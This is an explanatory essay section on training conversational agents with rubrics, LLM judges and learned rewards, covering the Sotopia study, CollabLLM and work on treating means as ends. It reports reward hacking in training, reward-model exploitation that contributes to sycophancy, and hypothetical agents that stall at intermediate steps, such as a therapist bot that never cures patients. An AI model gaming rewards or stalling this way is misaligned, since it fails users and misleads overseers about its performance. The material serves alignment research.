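A designer who can name the qualities that matter but can't compute them can write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have a language model score conversations against it. Van Roy mentions an early version called Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and an AI system judges how well behaviour follows them. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model trained on votes, because anyone can read the criteria.

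In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Microsoft and several universities trained a 7-billion-parameter model in Sotopia, a simulation in which two characters, such as a buyer and a seller, talk to each other with private goals and secrets. The model played both characters. After each conversation, GPT-5 scored each character on a rubric of seven criteria, and the combined score became that character's reward.

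| Criterion | Range |
|---|---|
| Goal completion, believability, knowledge | 0 to 10 each |
| Keeping secrets, following social rules | −10 to 0 each |
| Relationship, financial benefit | −5 to 5 each |

If the scores are added together, a character who loses 6 points for revealing a secret but gains 7 for goal completion ends with a higher total. A designer who wants secrecy to take priority over goal completion has to keep the two scores separate, as with honesty and comfort.

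A judge can check secrets and goals here because the characters' profiles state them. A real buyer's highest acceptable price may never appear in the transcript, so a judge given a rubric that mentions it would have to guess.

In 100 conversations with the untrained model, the trained model scored moderately higher on the training criteria. It improved more on criteria outside the reward, such as willingness to compromise. But GPT-5 also judged these tests, so they don't show that people would find the trained model more socially skilled.

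The researchers also had trouble with reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. Each conversation got a single score at the end, so bad turns earned credit if the conversation ended well. The small models often repeated their instructions or mixed languages. The problem was worse in Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities, where one team wins even if everyone plays badly. Training produced little of use without measures to reduce reward hacking. The researchers had GPT-5 check every turn and gave no reward to turns that failed. They also started from good example conversations and stopped training early.

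Rubrics depend on the judge applying them consistently. Dragan describes asking a model whether it would make people think they were happy if real happiness were too hard to provide. The model answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it could answer in one word. She thinks current models often contain information about what people want, but designers lack a reliable way to turn it into a training target. Anthropic says frontier models are known to exploit biases in reward models, and that this contributes to sycophancy.

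### Judging more than the last turn

Most comparison data isn't well suited to judging whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that widely used collections consist mainly of single replies, or of conversations that differ only in the last turn. A reward model trained on them gets little training in detecting, for example, that an agent lost track of a request made four turns earlier.

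The researchers therefore generated pairs of conversations that differ throughout. Starting from the opening of an existing conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro played both user and assistant for up to five turns. The assistant answered normally in one version, while in the other it received altered instructions every turn that made its replies slightly worse. Nobody had to judge the results, because the researchers knew which version they had made worse.

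They added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the combined set. An assistant then wrote two, four or eight candidate replies per turn, and the reward model picked one. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting three-turn conversations to those guided by a reward model trained on the original data alone, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the added conversations, so the reward model may have learned that model's preferences in particular.

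A score for a complete conversation comes too late to help the agent choose its next reply. One solution, used in the training method CollabLLM, is to simulate the rest of the conversation. A user simulator and the agent continue the conversation several times from each candidate reply, a judge scores each result, and the average of those scores becomes the reply's score.

Suppose a user asks for a letter of complaint. If the agent writes it at once, the judge gives the letter 5 out of 10. If the agent first asks what the user wants from the company, three simulated continuations lead to letters that score 7, 8 and 9, so the question gets their average, 8. This advantage depends on the simulated users being realistic. If half of real users would leave instead of answering, and an abandoned chat scores 0, the question should score only 4.

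Sotopia-RL instead addresses the same problem with a learned reward model that scores individual utterances on Sotopia's criteria. Jiang and colleagues trained their own model on scores for whole conversations, and in their tests it did better against the untrained model than the Sotopia-RL model did. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the timing of the reward may not be the reason.

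### Mistaking value for reward

The score of 8 for asking a question is a value, an estimate of how well things will turn out from there. An agent should pick the reply with the highest value, but it is a mistake to give it that value as a reward every turn and train it to maximise the total.

Suppose a support agent's reward each turn is the judge's estimate of the chance that the user's problem will eventually be solved. A good diagnostic question raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, and fixing the problem raises it to 1. An agent that asks one question and then fixes the problem earns 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, while an agent that asks five questions first, with the estimate staying at 0.7, earns 5 × 0.7 + 1 = 4.5.

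Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small error of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the ordinary state has a small probability ε of reaching the stepping stone. It can then stay there or move to the goal, which returns it to the ordinary state.

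With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps pursuing the goal averages a true reward of 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 points because it leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, pursuing the goal earns 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Comparisons can cause this error without anyone intending it. Suppose a judge compares two support chats, both cut off before any repair. In one, the agent has just asked about the light on the router, and in the other it has commented on the weather. The judge sensibly prefers the first because it is more likely to lead to a repair. The usual formula assumes that judges consider only what has already happened, so it assigns reward to the question itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if judges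 choose by value and compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states.

There is some evidence from video games that an agent trained on a learned reward can stay at an intermediate step instead of reaching the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, one such agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. For dialogue, Marklund and colleagues offer only a hypothetical case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin by asking a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, and then for longer. A reward model trained on good therapists' transcripts would probably reward the first minute of restraint. A cured patient stops coming, so the agent could collect more reward by repeatedly asking for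 one minute than by curing the patient.

Their theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and they say real reward models are unlikely to fit their exact definition of the error. But they identify two conditions that make the error dangerous, and many conversations meet both. The agent can rarely reach the valuable outcome, because a solved problem usually ends the chat, but it can easily repeat the steps that lead there. The danger is smaller if the developer trains each reply separately, because the agent then can't gain later rewards by stalling.

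One remedy is to reward the change in value, as SCOPE does with its scores. The support agent then earns 0.2 for the first useful question, nothing for four more that leave the estimate at 0.7, and 0.3 for the repair. The total is 0.5 with or without the extra questions, and a small turn penalty would give the shorter conversation a higher total. This assumes the judge's estimates are right, because an agent that can make a repair look likely still earns reward for doing so.

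Another approach is to change the formula that models judges' choices. Van Roy describes one that adds the value of each option's final state to the rewards already earned, and learns both from the comparisons. Having judges compare finished conversations also helps, because they have less to anticipate. But they may still be guessing about what happens after the chat, such as whether a repair will last, and a reward model trained on their choices will give higher scores to whatever made them optimistic.
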